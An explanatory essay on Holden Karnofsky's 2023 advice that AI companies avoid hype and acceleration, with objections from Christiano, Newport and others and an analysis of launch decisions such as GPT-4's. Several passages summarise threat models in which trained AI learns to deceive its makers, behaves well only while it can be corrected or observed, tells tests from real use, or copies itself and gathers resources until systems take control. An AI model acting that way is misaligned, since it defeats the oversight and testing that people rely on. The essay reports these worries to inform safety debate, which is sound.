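# Holden Karnofsky's advice that AI companies avoid hype and acceleration

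## What Karnofsky asked AI companies to do

On 20 February 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *What AI companies can do today to help*, a blog post of advice to the major AI companies. He meant those advancing the state of the art, or likely to have a large say in how people use very powerful AI. One short part of the post asked them to avoid "unnecessary hype and acceleration". He thought they should do less to excite people about AI and less to speed up the arrival of very powerful systems, because the world was not ready for such systems and would do better with more time.

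Karnofsky came to the subject from philanthropy. In 2007 he cofounded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save lives most cost-effectively. He later cofounded Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), where he oversaw billions of dollars in grants. Wiblin and Harris recount in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023) that he was at first sceptical that AI was important or risky, but later made its risks the focus of his work. AI companies had some reason to listen to him because Open Philanthropy, according to Harvard's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015.

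*About (+highlights)* explains that Karnofsky named his blog Cold Takes because he wrote most of the posts at least a month before publishing them. The blog's central series argues that advanced AI could make the 21st century the most important in human history. In early 2023 he was publishing a sequel on what people could do about it, with posts on spreading messages (25 January), jobs (10 February), AI companies (20 February) and governments (24 February). OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three months before the post on companies. Three days after that post, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), Karnofsky announced that he would spend some months working on AI safety standards. He hoped the major labs, which he had just advised, would sign them.

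### The picture of AI behind the advice

The advice's assumptions about the future center on transformative AI, which Karnofsky defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on the AI's effects, so a system could qualify by doing all the work of human scientists on some revolutionary technology, or by performing, at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. It would not need consciousness or every human skill.

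In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Five years later, *AI Timelines* put it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In the February 2023 post he called it at least 10% likely within ten years. The window for the 10% estimate shortened mostly because time had passed, as its end date moved only from 2036 to 2033.

He also thought such AI could be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its makers never intended. As he summarised the worry in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, developers train AI by trial and error, and people who are mistaken about a question will reward a system for the wrong answer, which may teach it to deceive them. A capable system might also behave well only while humans can still correct it, in which case testing it beforehand would not reveal the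 problem. If companies then spread millions of such systems through the economy, Karnofsky argued, the systems could together take control of the world, even if none was more capable than a very capable human.

Karnofsky divided AI developers into cautious ones, who took misalignment seriously, and incautious ones, who wanted to deploy AI for their own gain and thought little about the danger to others. Ideally, the cautious developers would have the more powerful systems and could take their time over safety. But a cautious developer could cause a catastrophe itself by moving too fast, or let someone else cause one by moving too slowly. Karnofsky therefore wanted cautious developers to keep competing without speeding up the race more than necessary, and he did not ask any company in the post to stop building AI.

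### The request and its hedges

Karnofsky summed up his advice on hype and acceleration as a default: "The fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better." Demos show investors and rivals what AI can now do, and breakthrough papers may also show them how to do it.

Karnofsky hedged almost all of this advice. He presented the default as something he "generally" thought, and conceded that it involves tricky trade-offs in practice, because AI companies need to recruit and raise money, and an impressive demo helps with both. He also wrote that he did not think it "clear-cut that hype and acceleration are bad", though his best guess was that they are.

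The advice also depends on the word "unnecessary", which implies that running a successful AI company involves some hype and some acceleration. Karnofsky did not say how much. The sentence could be read strictly, as a near-ban on publicity, or loosely enough to permit nearly anything, because someone at the company will consider almost any product launch necessary.

### Hype, acceleration and racing

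Karnofsky mostly used "hype and acceleration" as a single phrase and defined neither term. Hype differs from acceleration, and both differ from racing, which is a large part of what he feared they would lead to.

Hype is excitement about AI capabilities that draws money, talent and competitors into the field, whether or not the claims behind it are true. Acceleration is anything that makes very powerful AI arrive sooner. Racing is when competitors speed up and cut safety work because they fear being overtaken.

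Hype and acceleration can occur separately. If a company discovers how to train its models with half the computing power and tells nobody, its next system arrives earlier without any hype. Suppose instead that a start-up stages a demo that its product cannot live up to, and the press covers it for a week before everyone forgets it. That is hype, but it accelerates AI development very little unless investors move their money during that week. Companies can also race without publicity. For example, one company might give a strong new model to a few customers without announcing it, and a rival that hears about it from one of them might drop a month of safety tests to release its own model sooner.

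In practice the three tend to reinforce one another. Karnofsky worried about too much money arriving too fast and many incautious companies rushing as a result.

ChatGPT is an awkward case for a rule about flashy demos. According to an account that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, the launch was so low-key that many OpenAI employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realise it had happened. Some who did know bet on how many users it would have in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the product reached a million within five days. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn and then changed its mind, according to a *Forbes* report quoted by Willison (2025). Judged by its flashiness, the release would have looked fairly harmless. A company can announce a product quietly and still cause excitement if people take to it.

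### The other recommendations

Karnofsky's advice on hype was one item in a longer list, which began with what he called basics. He said companies should prioritize alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and find ways to let outside researchers take part. They should build stronger security than their commercial needs require, since adequate protection against theft could easily take years. They should also help develop safety standards that specify in advance which observations would mark a system as dangerous and how the company will respond.

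Besides avoiding hype and acceleration, Karnofsky wanted companies to prepare for decisions that would cost them money. Leaders of an ordinary corporation have legal duties to its shareholders, and he worried that shareholders could sue them for holding back a product that put the whole world at risk. He preferred structures that gave leaders more freedom, such as a public benefit corporation or a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. He wanted companies to have early discussions about when they would stop training more powerful models and whom they would tell if they believed they were building something dangerous. He also wanted them to pick employees and investors who could accept such choices. He thought public commitments would help too, but that they should generally be non-binding because nobody can foresee the circumstances in enough detail.

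Karnofsky also put the hype advice in a more practical form. He wanted companies to have a process for hard questions, including whether to publish the latest research breakthrough and whether to release a product that might add to hype and acceleration. An advisory board or an internal task force could weigh the consequences for the world as well as for the company. This process would cover more cases than the default about demos. In November 2022, a board that asked what a chatbot might set off, rather than how showy its launch would be, would at least have asked the right question, although the betting pool suggests that it might well have got the answer wrong.

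Karnofsky also wanted careful companies to succeed, which meant raising money, hiring well and remaining able to build cutting-edge systems. He said little about this only because he expected companies to attend to it anyway. This goal conflicts with his advice to avoid acceleration, because a company stays at the cutting edge by building more capable systems. He described the position as a tightrope. In his earlier post on jobs, he had allowed that people who join AI companies might do more harm than good by helping them push ahead, and called this "a pretty reasonable take".

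Karnofsky maintained that all of his suggestions were realistic. For each one, he said, he could name more than one AI company that had made a serious effort, beyond what profit-seeking alone would have produced. He chose not to name them, so readers of the post cannot tell which companies he believed had already held something back out of concern about hype.

### Open models and government attention

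Karnofsky listed some things that AI companies present as good for society but that he doubted were crucial for the risks he cared about. One was restricting access to models so that people cannot use them to make pornography or misleading images. He supported versions of this, but wrote that for the largest risks, the hype from seeing what a system can do might be more dangerous than the direct harms.

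Karnofsky also discussed open-sourcing, the practice of releasing a model for anyone to run and modify. His post exists in two versions, and the copy on the forum LessWrong gives much better support for calling him an opponent of open models than the one on the blog Cold Takes. In the blog version, *What AI companies can do today to help*, he says of open-sourcing, "I don't tend to think this is highly beneficial" for the risks that most concern him, and adds that it could be beneficial in other ways. In the forum copy, he mostly sees it as "negative (or at best neutral)" for those risks. The forum copy's opening summary also lists open-sourcing among the things he is less excited about, while the blog's summary omits it. The blog says that giving everyone access as soon as possible is the wrong framework "for the long run", a qualifier the forum copy lacks. Both versions connect open-sourcing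 to his main advice, arguing that it can contribute to hype and acceleration and could make safety standards harder to enforce.

He also thought that AI companies should generally not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI, though forming relationships with policymakers could be good. His reasoning draws on a story from *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, which he had published on Cold Takes in January. Someone tries to persuade a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend absorbs only the first point, which is easier to understand, and rushes to make sure that the right people build powerful AI first. Karnofsky called this the competition frame and contrasted it with a caution frame, in which a furious race could leave everyone worse off. He saw merit in both but expected people to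 overrate competition, and he was especially worried about people in and around governments, above all in national security.

Four days after the post on companies, Karnofsky gave his advice to governments in Cold Takes' *How major governments can help with the most important century*. His first suggestion was to avoid premature action, including any increase in research on making AI more capable. He argued that governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, and that too little was known about the situations the rules would have to fit. He hoped that states would eventually enforce safety standards, and he wanted them to keep their options open until then.

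Sam Ward, commenting on the LessWrong copy, agreed with almost all of Karnofsky's post but thought government was better suited to the problem than business. Ward wrote that corporations from the East India Company to the tobacco firms had ignored the damage they did to others, whereas governments have at least some incentive to look after the public. Karnofsky replied that there was truth in this, but that premature government involvement also had big downsides.

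### His wife's stake in the companies

In the post's first footnote, Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both AI companies. He repeated the disclosure about OpenAI in the last footnote because he had linked to the company as an example of a for-profit controlled by a nonprofit. The footnotes do not give her position, but she was Anthropic's president by July 2023, when Wiblin and Harris published their interview with him. In the interview, he told listeners that his conflict of interest was a reason not to trust any recommendation he might make about which lab to join.

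It is hard to say which way his household's financial interest would have biased Karnofsky's advice. Less hype would presumably reduce investment in AI companies and lower their share prices, so on that point he was arguing against that interest. His hope that careful companies would succeed fits it better, since Anthropic presents itself as a careful company. In April 2024 a commenter on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he was considering steps such as turning equity into cash. Karnofsky answered two weeks later that his wife was not then planning to sell all of her equity.

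## The argument and the objections to it

Karnofsky made his case against hype and acceleration in a few short paragraphs and a footnote. It rests on four premises:

- The world would be better off with more time before transformative AI arrives.
- Hype shortens that time by drawing money and careless companies into the field.
- Hype does little to teach society about the risks.
- A single company that holds back makes a difference.

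He argued for the first three and more or less assumed the last.

### More time would help

In the post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky hoped that more people would come to understand the main risks over time. He thought that alignment research, safety standards and security were at a very early stage. He expected very powerful AI to change the world explosively fast, so he doubted that society could deal with problems as they arose and thought people would have to prepare in advance.

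Karnofsky was blunter eight months later in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and in roughly the current way. He thought even decades of hard work might not be enough to prepare, since nobody can schedule a breakthrough in alignment. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on making general-purpose AI more capable and on building more of the chips that train it. Such a pause would go much further than asking companies for fewer flashy demos.

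Delay may also have drawbacks, and Karnofsky raised two of them in his footnote. One is hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that could make progress abrupt if developers put off work on AI and then resume it. If someone built an extremely powerful system in 50 years rather than tomorrow, many more people might be able to run many more copies of it, and everything would happen faster. For example, if the world's computing power doubled every two years, there would be room for 32 times as many copies after a ten-year delay.

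Some kinds of delay create more overhang than others. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky worried that a temporary ban on large training runs that left chip production and research on algorithms alone could lead to much faster progress afterward than if there had been no ban. Less hype should not have quite this effect, because investors who are less excited about AI will presumably pay for fewer chips as well as fewer training runs, so less unused hardware will pile up.

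The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out a more general version of the worry in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that easy improvements accumulate in a neglected area until money arrives and people make them all at once, so making some of them early slows progress later. His example was language-model agents, programs that use a language model to pursue a goal in a series of steps. He guessed that work on agents that sped AI up by one day in 2023 would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that an extra day would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers could then study systems much closer to the ones that worried them.

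Suppose that speeding AI up by one day now gives back a fraction *r* of a day later, and that a later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now. The world then loses 1 and gains *r* × *v*. Christiano's guesses were 0.5 for *r* and 2 for *v*, which breaks even. If *r* is 0.9 the world gains, and if *r* is 0 it loses a day. Christiano thought the value of time for making policy was growing even faster, so he considered the trade probably favourable.

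This does little to justify hype in general. Christiano noted that *r* must average zero across all forms of progress, because speeding everything up by a day only brings powerful AI a day closer. He put *r* above zero for software and well below zero for more and better computing hardware. Publicity that draws money into the whole industry, including chip factories, would presumably have an *r* near zero. Christiano did think the world would have been safer if someone had spent $250 million in 2012 to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, because further progress would then have been slow and expensive. But by 2023 he expected acceleration to do more harm than good.

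The other drawback is political. People who are fairly happy with today's balance of power between countries may fear that it will get worse, and that a later start would let the wrong government lead on transformative AI. Karnofsky has some sympathy with this. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he hoped the United States and other democracies would keep their lead. He also thought a big lead might make it easier for a country to negotiate an end to racing, since a rival that broke the agreement could not win immediately. But a lead depends on relative speed, and publicity that shows foreign competitors what is possible may well narrow it.

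Karnofsky's main answer to both objections was his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and his impression was that many people at the major AI companies agreed. If they are right, there is little time for chips to pile up or for the balance of power to shift, but also very little time for researchers to prepare. This does not refute either objection, since someone who is sure that transformative AI is 40 years away can reasonably worry more about overhang. But a 10% chance of facing something this dangerous unprepared seems like enough to act on, and the ten-year period in Karnofsky's estimate has not yet ended.

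In the 2025 interview, he said he believed slowing AI down would be good for the world, though it would have been less valuable 10 or 20 years earlier. A slowdown then would have postponed the risk, but he did not think people would have done much with the extra time.

### Hype shortens that time

Karnofsky was mainly concerned about investment. A demo excites investors, who fund existing companies and new ones. The companies hire researchers and buy computing power, so AI improves sooner. Some of the new companies care little about misalignment, and they make it harder for everyone else to spend months on safety.

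It is hard to show that hype causes any of this. A demo of a capable model is publicity, but investors also learn from it what AI can do, and they might have learned the same thing from paying customers a few months later. To isolate the effect of hype, one would have to know how much money the same model would have attracted without fanfare. The quiet launch of ChatGPT showed that a model can attract a lot of money that way.

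Christiano was sceptical that publicity has much effect on the pace of AI. Progress also depends on chips, trained researchers, good ideas, commercial demand and the budgets of large technology companies. When people voiced extreme worries about media attention or a popular product, he felt the causes they named explained "way more than 100% of the variance". The people most eager to scale up AI were already running short of computing power and trained staff, so making more people eager would have less and less effect. He also doubted that ideas depend much on who publicises them. Within two months of OpenAI releasing GPT-3 in 2020, several people had independently discovered that the model did better if it reasoned step by step.

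Even so, Christiano attributed recent progress mainly to larger scale and greater efficiency, and scale costs money. He thought that if sharing information speeds AI up, it does so mostly by attracting interest and investment, the same mechanism Karnofsky describes. He also observed that AutoGPT and LangChain, two tools for building agents, seemed to have become popular before they worked in practice, which is at least a small example of excitement exceeding ability.

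In the 2025 interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, recalled that the main contenders in 2019 were OpenAI and DeepMind, that Anthropic joined them in 2021, and that the leaders of all three were then fairly worried about AI. Since then, he said, many companies with no interest in those worries had entered the field. Karnofsky broadly agreed, but suspected that some of the early leaders had been less worried than they claimed. Wiblin's history fits the fear about careless companies that Karnofsky expressed in 2023, but it fits equally well with AI having become useful enough to attract ordinary businesspeople.

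Karnofsky disagreed with people who thought in early 2023 that it was already too late to avoid hype. He argued that people quickly forget a story when the news moves on, and that AI still could not do many things, each of which could cause new excitement when it became possible. He also thought investment had "tons of room to go up from here".

Attention to AI has not faded. In Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), a June television interview, the computer scientist Cal Newport described how AI companies moved from one alarming message to another. They talked about the end of white-collar jobs through the autumn and winter, then switched in the spring to AI that improves itself. People may have forgotten particular stories, as Karnofsky expected, but new stories about AI replaced them.

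Karnofsky was right about investment, which has grown enormously. In July 2023 Christiano described the industry as putting billions of dollars into scaling up language models. By the spring of 2026, according to Newport, Anthropic and OpenAI were talking to bankers about going public. The "too late" objection was wrong when people first made it, because most of the money had yet to arrive. It is a better objection in 2026, when one more impressive demo probably changes fewer investors' minds than it would have in 2023.

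### Hype does not teach society about the risks

Others defend hype, saying it helps society see what is coming. Karnofsky replied that it gives people a skewed picture, and he feared they would react like the friend in his January essay on Cold Takes, who rushed to get the right people to build AI first. He wrote in that essay that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, but he felt he should not give examples, so the claim is hard to check.

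In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky had explained why he expected this reaction. He argued that people get more excited about helping the good side win than about helping everyone avoid an accident, and that they tend to be too confident about which side is good. Speeding up a favourite company or country is also lucrative and fun, and caution rarely is. Many people also find it hard to take misaligned AI seriously because it sounds like *The Terminator*, whereas anyone can fear falling behind a rival. Even so, he was unsure whether caution mattered more than who builds AI first.

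Karnofsky was not counting on people to learn from accidents what they do not learn from demos. He imagined a series of worrying incidents, after which developers train their systems until the incidents become rare and everyone decides that the problem is solved. But the training might have taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody would catch them.

People who think superintelligence is far-fetched also have reason to dislike hype. A 2023 article from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, described AI as part of a decades-long growth in the role of mathematics and data, and warned that developers may come to believe their own marketing. On that view, hype makes AI seem more powerful than it is. Karnofsky complained instead that people who correctly see how powerful AI could become still miss the danger.

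Christiano was much more hopeful about what people would learn. He had helped to start ARC Evals (now METR), a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. He wanted it to publish more, including its tasks and results, detailed accounts of what models did well and badly, and even agent designs that might slightly improve on the state of the art. He accepted that publication could increase investment in AI, but thought it would still reduce risk considerably.

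One of Christiano's reasons was that developers who underestimate their own models will spend too little on precautions such as security. Another was that governments react to dangerous abilities only if they know about them. Even a careful company could make a fatal mistake by wrongly assuming that its model cannot tell a test from real use. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing information about capabilities at five to ten times the harm from acceleration. He thought the ratio was this high partly because people who build language models already have a good feel for what the models can do, so they learn little from a public report that may be very informative to officials.

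Christiano and Karnofsky were partly talking about different things. A report that lists a model's failures along with its successes is hardly a flashy demo, and a company could publish many such reports while following Karnofsky's advice. By 2025 Karnofsky himself thought that gathering and sharing evidence about AI's risks was one of the main ways a leading company could help. But some of what Christiano wanted to publish could help competitors directly, as a breakthrough paper does. They also disagreed, without data on either side, about how people respond to accurate information. Christiano expected governments to become more careful if they knew what AI could do, whereas Karnofsky feared they would try to build it first.

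An episode from 2026 gives each of them some support. According to Newport, Anthropic held meetings at the White House to explain how dangerous its new model Mythos was. His interviewer, Hari Sreenivasan, said the administration later barred foreign nationals from using the model. The government restricted a dangerous tool, as Christiano would have hoped, but it did so by nationality, which suggests that it was thinking about rivals as well as accidents.

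### Warnings as publicity

Newport thinks the warnings themselves are a form of publicity, and in *Dear AI Companies* (2026) called them "doom trolling". Anthropic had just published a report on the possibility of AI improving itself beyond human control. Newport compared this to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed.

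He argued that if AI companies truly believe their products could destroy the economy or the human species, they should stop building them at once and do everything they can to stop their competitors. Otherwise, he said, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He wanted them to behave like normal consumer companies, which explain what their products are good for and justify the costs.

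In the television interview, Newport suggested several ways companies might gain from alarming people. A dangerous technology sounds important, so investors may worry less about revenue. Many top engineers in San Francisco think of AI in apocalyptic terms, and a company that talks the same way may recruit them more easily. Warnings might also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But Newport thought the main explanation was that people in Silicon Valley simply talk like this. That weakens the charge of cynicism, since people who warn of disaster out of habit or conviction are not doing it to raise money.

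A reader commented on Newport's blog that the first half of his dilemma could have described fossil fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew their business was dangerous but carried on because profits overwhelmingly influence what corporations do. Another reader pointed out that the oil companies hid the danger while AI companies advertise it, though presumably also to attract investment.

The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility. A company might sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that its own stopping would not reduce the danger. That could be an excuse, but it is coherent and close to Karnofsky's own view.

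Warnings can be sincere and still work as hype. Karnofsky made this point himself in January 2023, when he wrote that "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". He also mentioned the argument, which he disagreed with, that efforts to raise awareness of AI's dangers had so far done more harm than good by increasing investment. His remedy, almost the opposite of Newport's, was for people to explain in detail how an AI system could come to deceive its makers and why it might harm them. Listeners who understood that would have less reason to rush to build one first.

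### One company's restraint helps

Even if hype is harmful, a company may doubt that avoiding it would achieve anything. Its competitors also want attention and can stage demos of their own to get it.

Karnofsky made a similar argument himself in 2025, when he worked at Anthropic and, as he admitted, was not a neutral party. He called it "really weird" to think, as many people do, that every AI company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. He said that too many of the companies do not believe in the risks or do not care about them, and that these companies would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down because they would find it easier to recruit people who want to win. He expected that if everyone who shared his worries stayed out of AI development, it would slow down only slightly, and he thought the result would be bad overall because the people left would be less careful.

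Wiblin suggested things might have been different around 2019, when a few worried people ran the leading companies and might have slowed down together. Karnofsky thought a withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed AI more, but still only moderately. He said safety-minded people were often the first to notice what AI could do, but others were probably not far behind.

These remarks are in tension with the advice he gave in 2023, but they do not quite contradict it, because a company that gives up flashy demos stays in business. A company that leaves the race loses its customers and staff to its competitors, but one that avoids hype may deprive its competitors of funding, since some investors who see an impressive demo back a rival or a new start-up instead. Restraint therefore helps most when a company has something that nobody else can yet show, and very little when several others could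 soon show the same thing.

Another objection is that deliberately speeding up AI as a whole might be worth it if this helps a careful company succeed, since a company that falls behind has less influence. In the 2023 footnote, Karnofsky called this "a valid consideration" and said it was why he had described the trade-offs as tricky. He explained the benefits of success more fully in 2025, arguing that a leading company can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, and can put pressure on competitors by attracting staff with its responsible behavior. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has since given a similar reason for not slowing down alone.

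But any company can use this argument, since few think of themselves as the careless one. Karnofsky warned in 2021 that people are overconfident about who the good guys are and are drawn to conclusions that happen to be lucrative. In the 2023 post, he wrote that when an AI company says a decision is for the benefit of humanity, he often asks himself whether simply wanting to make money would justify the same decision. It would justify staging an impressive demo, which is a reason to doubt a company that says its demo is meant to help a careful company succeed.

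Other critics thought Karnofsky asked for far too little. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, wrote that AI companies should shut down their AI research, perhaps for the next few centuries. He thought regulation and gentle persuasion would fail to bring this about, and proposed making AI research morally shameful so that people would refuse to fund it or work in it. Another commenter replied that too much money was going into the industry for it to stop.

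Karnofsky answered that a reliable, worldwide way to slow or stop AI development would be worth considering. But he did not think advising particular companies to shut down was a promising step towards one. He thought partial progress was "worse than none" if it slowed only the more cautious companies.

Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to government action in *We're Not Ready*. He thought it would probably be good for the United States to ban by law the training of models larger than the current best until scientists could show that the risks were limited. He would oppose a pause based on patchily enforced executive orders that the next president was likely to reverse. He held both opinions with little confidence.

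His reply to the commenter also applies to his own advice. Companies that worry about AI risk are the most likely to heed a request for less hype, so it could slow them down without slowing the careless ones. The word "unnecessary" protects careful companies somewhat, but the more publicity they need to keep up with competitors, the less the advice restricts them.

### Which premises matter most

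The advice depends most on the claims that more time would help, that hype reduces that time, and that one company can preserve some of it. If any of these is false, a company gains nothing by giving up publicity. The claim about teaching matters less, because hype could teach people something useful and still do more harm than good. That claim would be decisive only if the benefits of ordinary publicity exceeded its harms by a ratio close to the one Christiano guessed for information about capabilities.

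The premise that more time would help depends partly on a forecast and partly on a judgement about how seriously to take a 10% chance of something terrible. The other premises are empirical, and researchers could test them by studying what investors do after a launch, what the public and officials learn from it, and whether competitors change their plans when a company holds something back. Until someone does, the claim that one company's restraint helps looks like the weakest premise, and Karnofsky has given some of the best reasons to doubt it.

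## What the advice means for a product launch

A company that accepts Karnofsky's advice still has at least six choices to make about its next model: whether to release it, when, to whom, how far ahead of the public frontier (the most capable AI that outsiders can already use) it should be, how much to publicize it, and how much technical detail to share. Karnofsky never went through these choices one by one, but his reasons for avoiding hype and acceleration are relevant to all six.

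### Whether and when to release

The surest way to avoid hype is not to release a model, but the company then loses all the model's revenue and users lose any benefit from it. Acceleration may continue anyway, because the company can still use the model internally to write code and run experiments.

Delay is a milder option. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude in 2022, and companies have delayed launches since, though often for security reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI postponed a model that "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Two months later, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

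Karnofsky's argument favours delay most when somebody uses the extra time for safety. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and working on its safety before launching it in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, gives the company's worries about racing as one reason for spending that time. It also describes the launch as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. A company that waits loses some of that learning, because it finds out how people misuse a product, or trust it too much, largely by watching them use it.

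Delay also upsets people with a stake in the company. Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that he would not want to run a company that was holding back a profitable system while "angry employees and investors" asked about the value of their shares. Selling shares to the public adds to this pressure. In Morningstar's interview *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit income from the most capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research.

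In a 2026 statement that Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reproduced on his website, AI company leaders wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They have an interest in people believing this, but it is probably true.

### How far ahead to be

The size of a new model's lead may matter more than anything the company says about it, because investors and rivals learn little from a model that only matches what they can already use. Karnofsky's advice therefore favours small steps. A company could wait until a rival catches up, or release a weaker version of its model. But customers pay for the lead, and ambitious researchers want to work on the best system, so a company has the most to lose from holding back when its lead is large, which is also when holding back would do the most good.

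### Who gets access

A company can offer a model to a few selected customers, sell it to any developer who wants to build on it, or put it on a free website. The early history of ChatGPT suggests that this choice has a large effect on hype.

In early 2023, commenters on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* debated why ChatGPT had succeeded. One thought most of the excitement came from its being free and having a convenient chat window. Another disagreed, having tested an older OpenAI model in conversation and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. But OpenAI had released a closer relative of ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, to developers only a few days before ChatGPT. Few people outside the industry noticed that model, whereas ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. The comparison is rough because the two products were not identical, but easy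 access seems to explain a lot of the difference.

Narrow access therefore suits Karnofsky's purpose and still brings in some revenue. But everyone else goes without the product, and the company learns less because a few vetted customers won't use it in as many unusual ways as millions of people would. The restriction may also be short. In June 2026 OpenAI shared GPT-5.6 with only a small group of partners at the US government's request, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. The public launch followed about two weeks later, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delay* (2026).

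Karnofsky also wanted companies to consider which safety researchers should get access to their models, and how much. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The testers found the model ineffective at this, but they could not train it further for the task and did not have the final version. A company can learn a lot by giving researchers such access, with little publicity but no revenue.

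### How loudly to announce it, and what to publish

Publicity is the easiest part of a launch to change. A company can drop the staged demo and still sell the product. It will probably attract fewer recruits and investors, and some people who would have benefited from the product won't hear of it. If Christiano is right about the value of accurate information, the company should still publish what the model does well and badly, in a form that officials will read even if journalists might not.

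Disclosing technical details about a model helps competitors copy it, but also helps critics check it. OpenAI published test results and demos of GPT-4 but almost nothing about its size, training data, hardware or methods. It thus followed Karnofsky's default advice against publishing breakthrough papers but not his advice against flashy demos.

Vincent collected the objections a day after the launch in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said that people need to know what went into a model to judge where it will fail, and that he would not trust a self-driving car trained without experience of snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that people would learn more about the models if more of them could study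 them, and OpenAI did give some research institutions access. That seems a reasonable compromise, although it lets OpenAI choose who can examine its models.

### The commercial-motive test

When a company calls a decision good for humanity, Karnofsky asks whether the wish to make money would also justify it. The same question can be used to test launch plans. His example in the Cold Takes post was training a model to avoid toxic language and chaotic behavior. Customers want this anyway, and it may do little about the larger risks that worried him.

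OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 is a good test case for the advice. The company gave both competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more dangerous. Commercial motives are enough to explain the secrecy, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI was being careful.

That does not make the decision wrong, because keeping a method secret slows competitors whatever the reason. But the motive helps predict what the company will do next, since one that keeps secrets for profit will presumably publish them when that becomes more profitable. Karnofsky also saw something encouraging in self-interested caution, writing in a footnote that if responsible behavior helps a company with publicity and recruiting, enough people must care about AI risk to reward it.

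One weakness of the test is that almost any decision fails it. A company might launch quietly to avoid regulators, restrict access to make the product seem exclusive, or delay to spare itself an embarrassing fault. The test is more useful when a decision passes, for example when a company gives up months of sales of a finished product that its rivals cannot match, because few companies would do that just to make money.

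### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI was concerned that launching GPT-4 might worsen racing and so lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner, which it called acceleration risk. It recruited forecasters for their numerical track records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how concrete indicators of this risk would be affected by changes to the launch, such as its timing, the communications strategy and the way OpenAI made money from the model.

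The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by another six months and announcing GPT-4 more quietly than OpenAI had announced GPT-3. OpenAI cautioned, based on recent launches, that quiet communications may have limited effect, particularly when a product's capabilities are new and easy to use. It did not name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description.

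In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's effect on other countries would probably come through increased demand there for competing products. This could happen without any competitor learning how GPT-4 worked. OpenAI also listed things that can speed up AI and that no launch plan would change, such as government innovation policies and the knowledge that scientists share informally.

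The forecasts support the direction of Karnofsky's advice on timing and publicity, but they are hard to use. OpenAI called its method "still experimental" and did not publish the indicators or the size of any predicted effect. Delaying six more months would hardly have been worth it to give the world one extra day, but if it would have given the world three extra months, OpenAI gave up a lot by going ahead. OpenAI launched without the extra delay, so nobody can check that forecast against events.

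### What experts thought of avoiding hype

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI ran a few weeks after the GPT-4 launch. Of the 92 people they invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. On a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), respondents rated 50 practices for companies trying to build AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches humans across a wide range of mental tasks.

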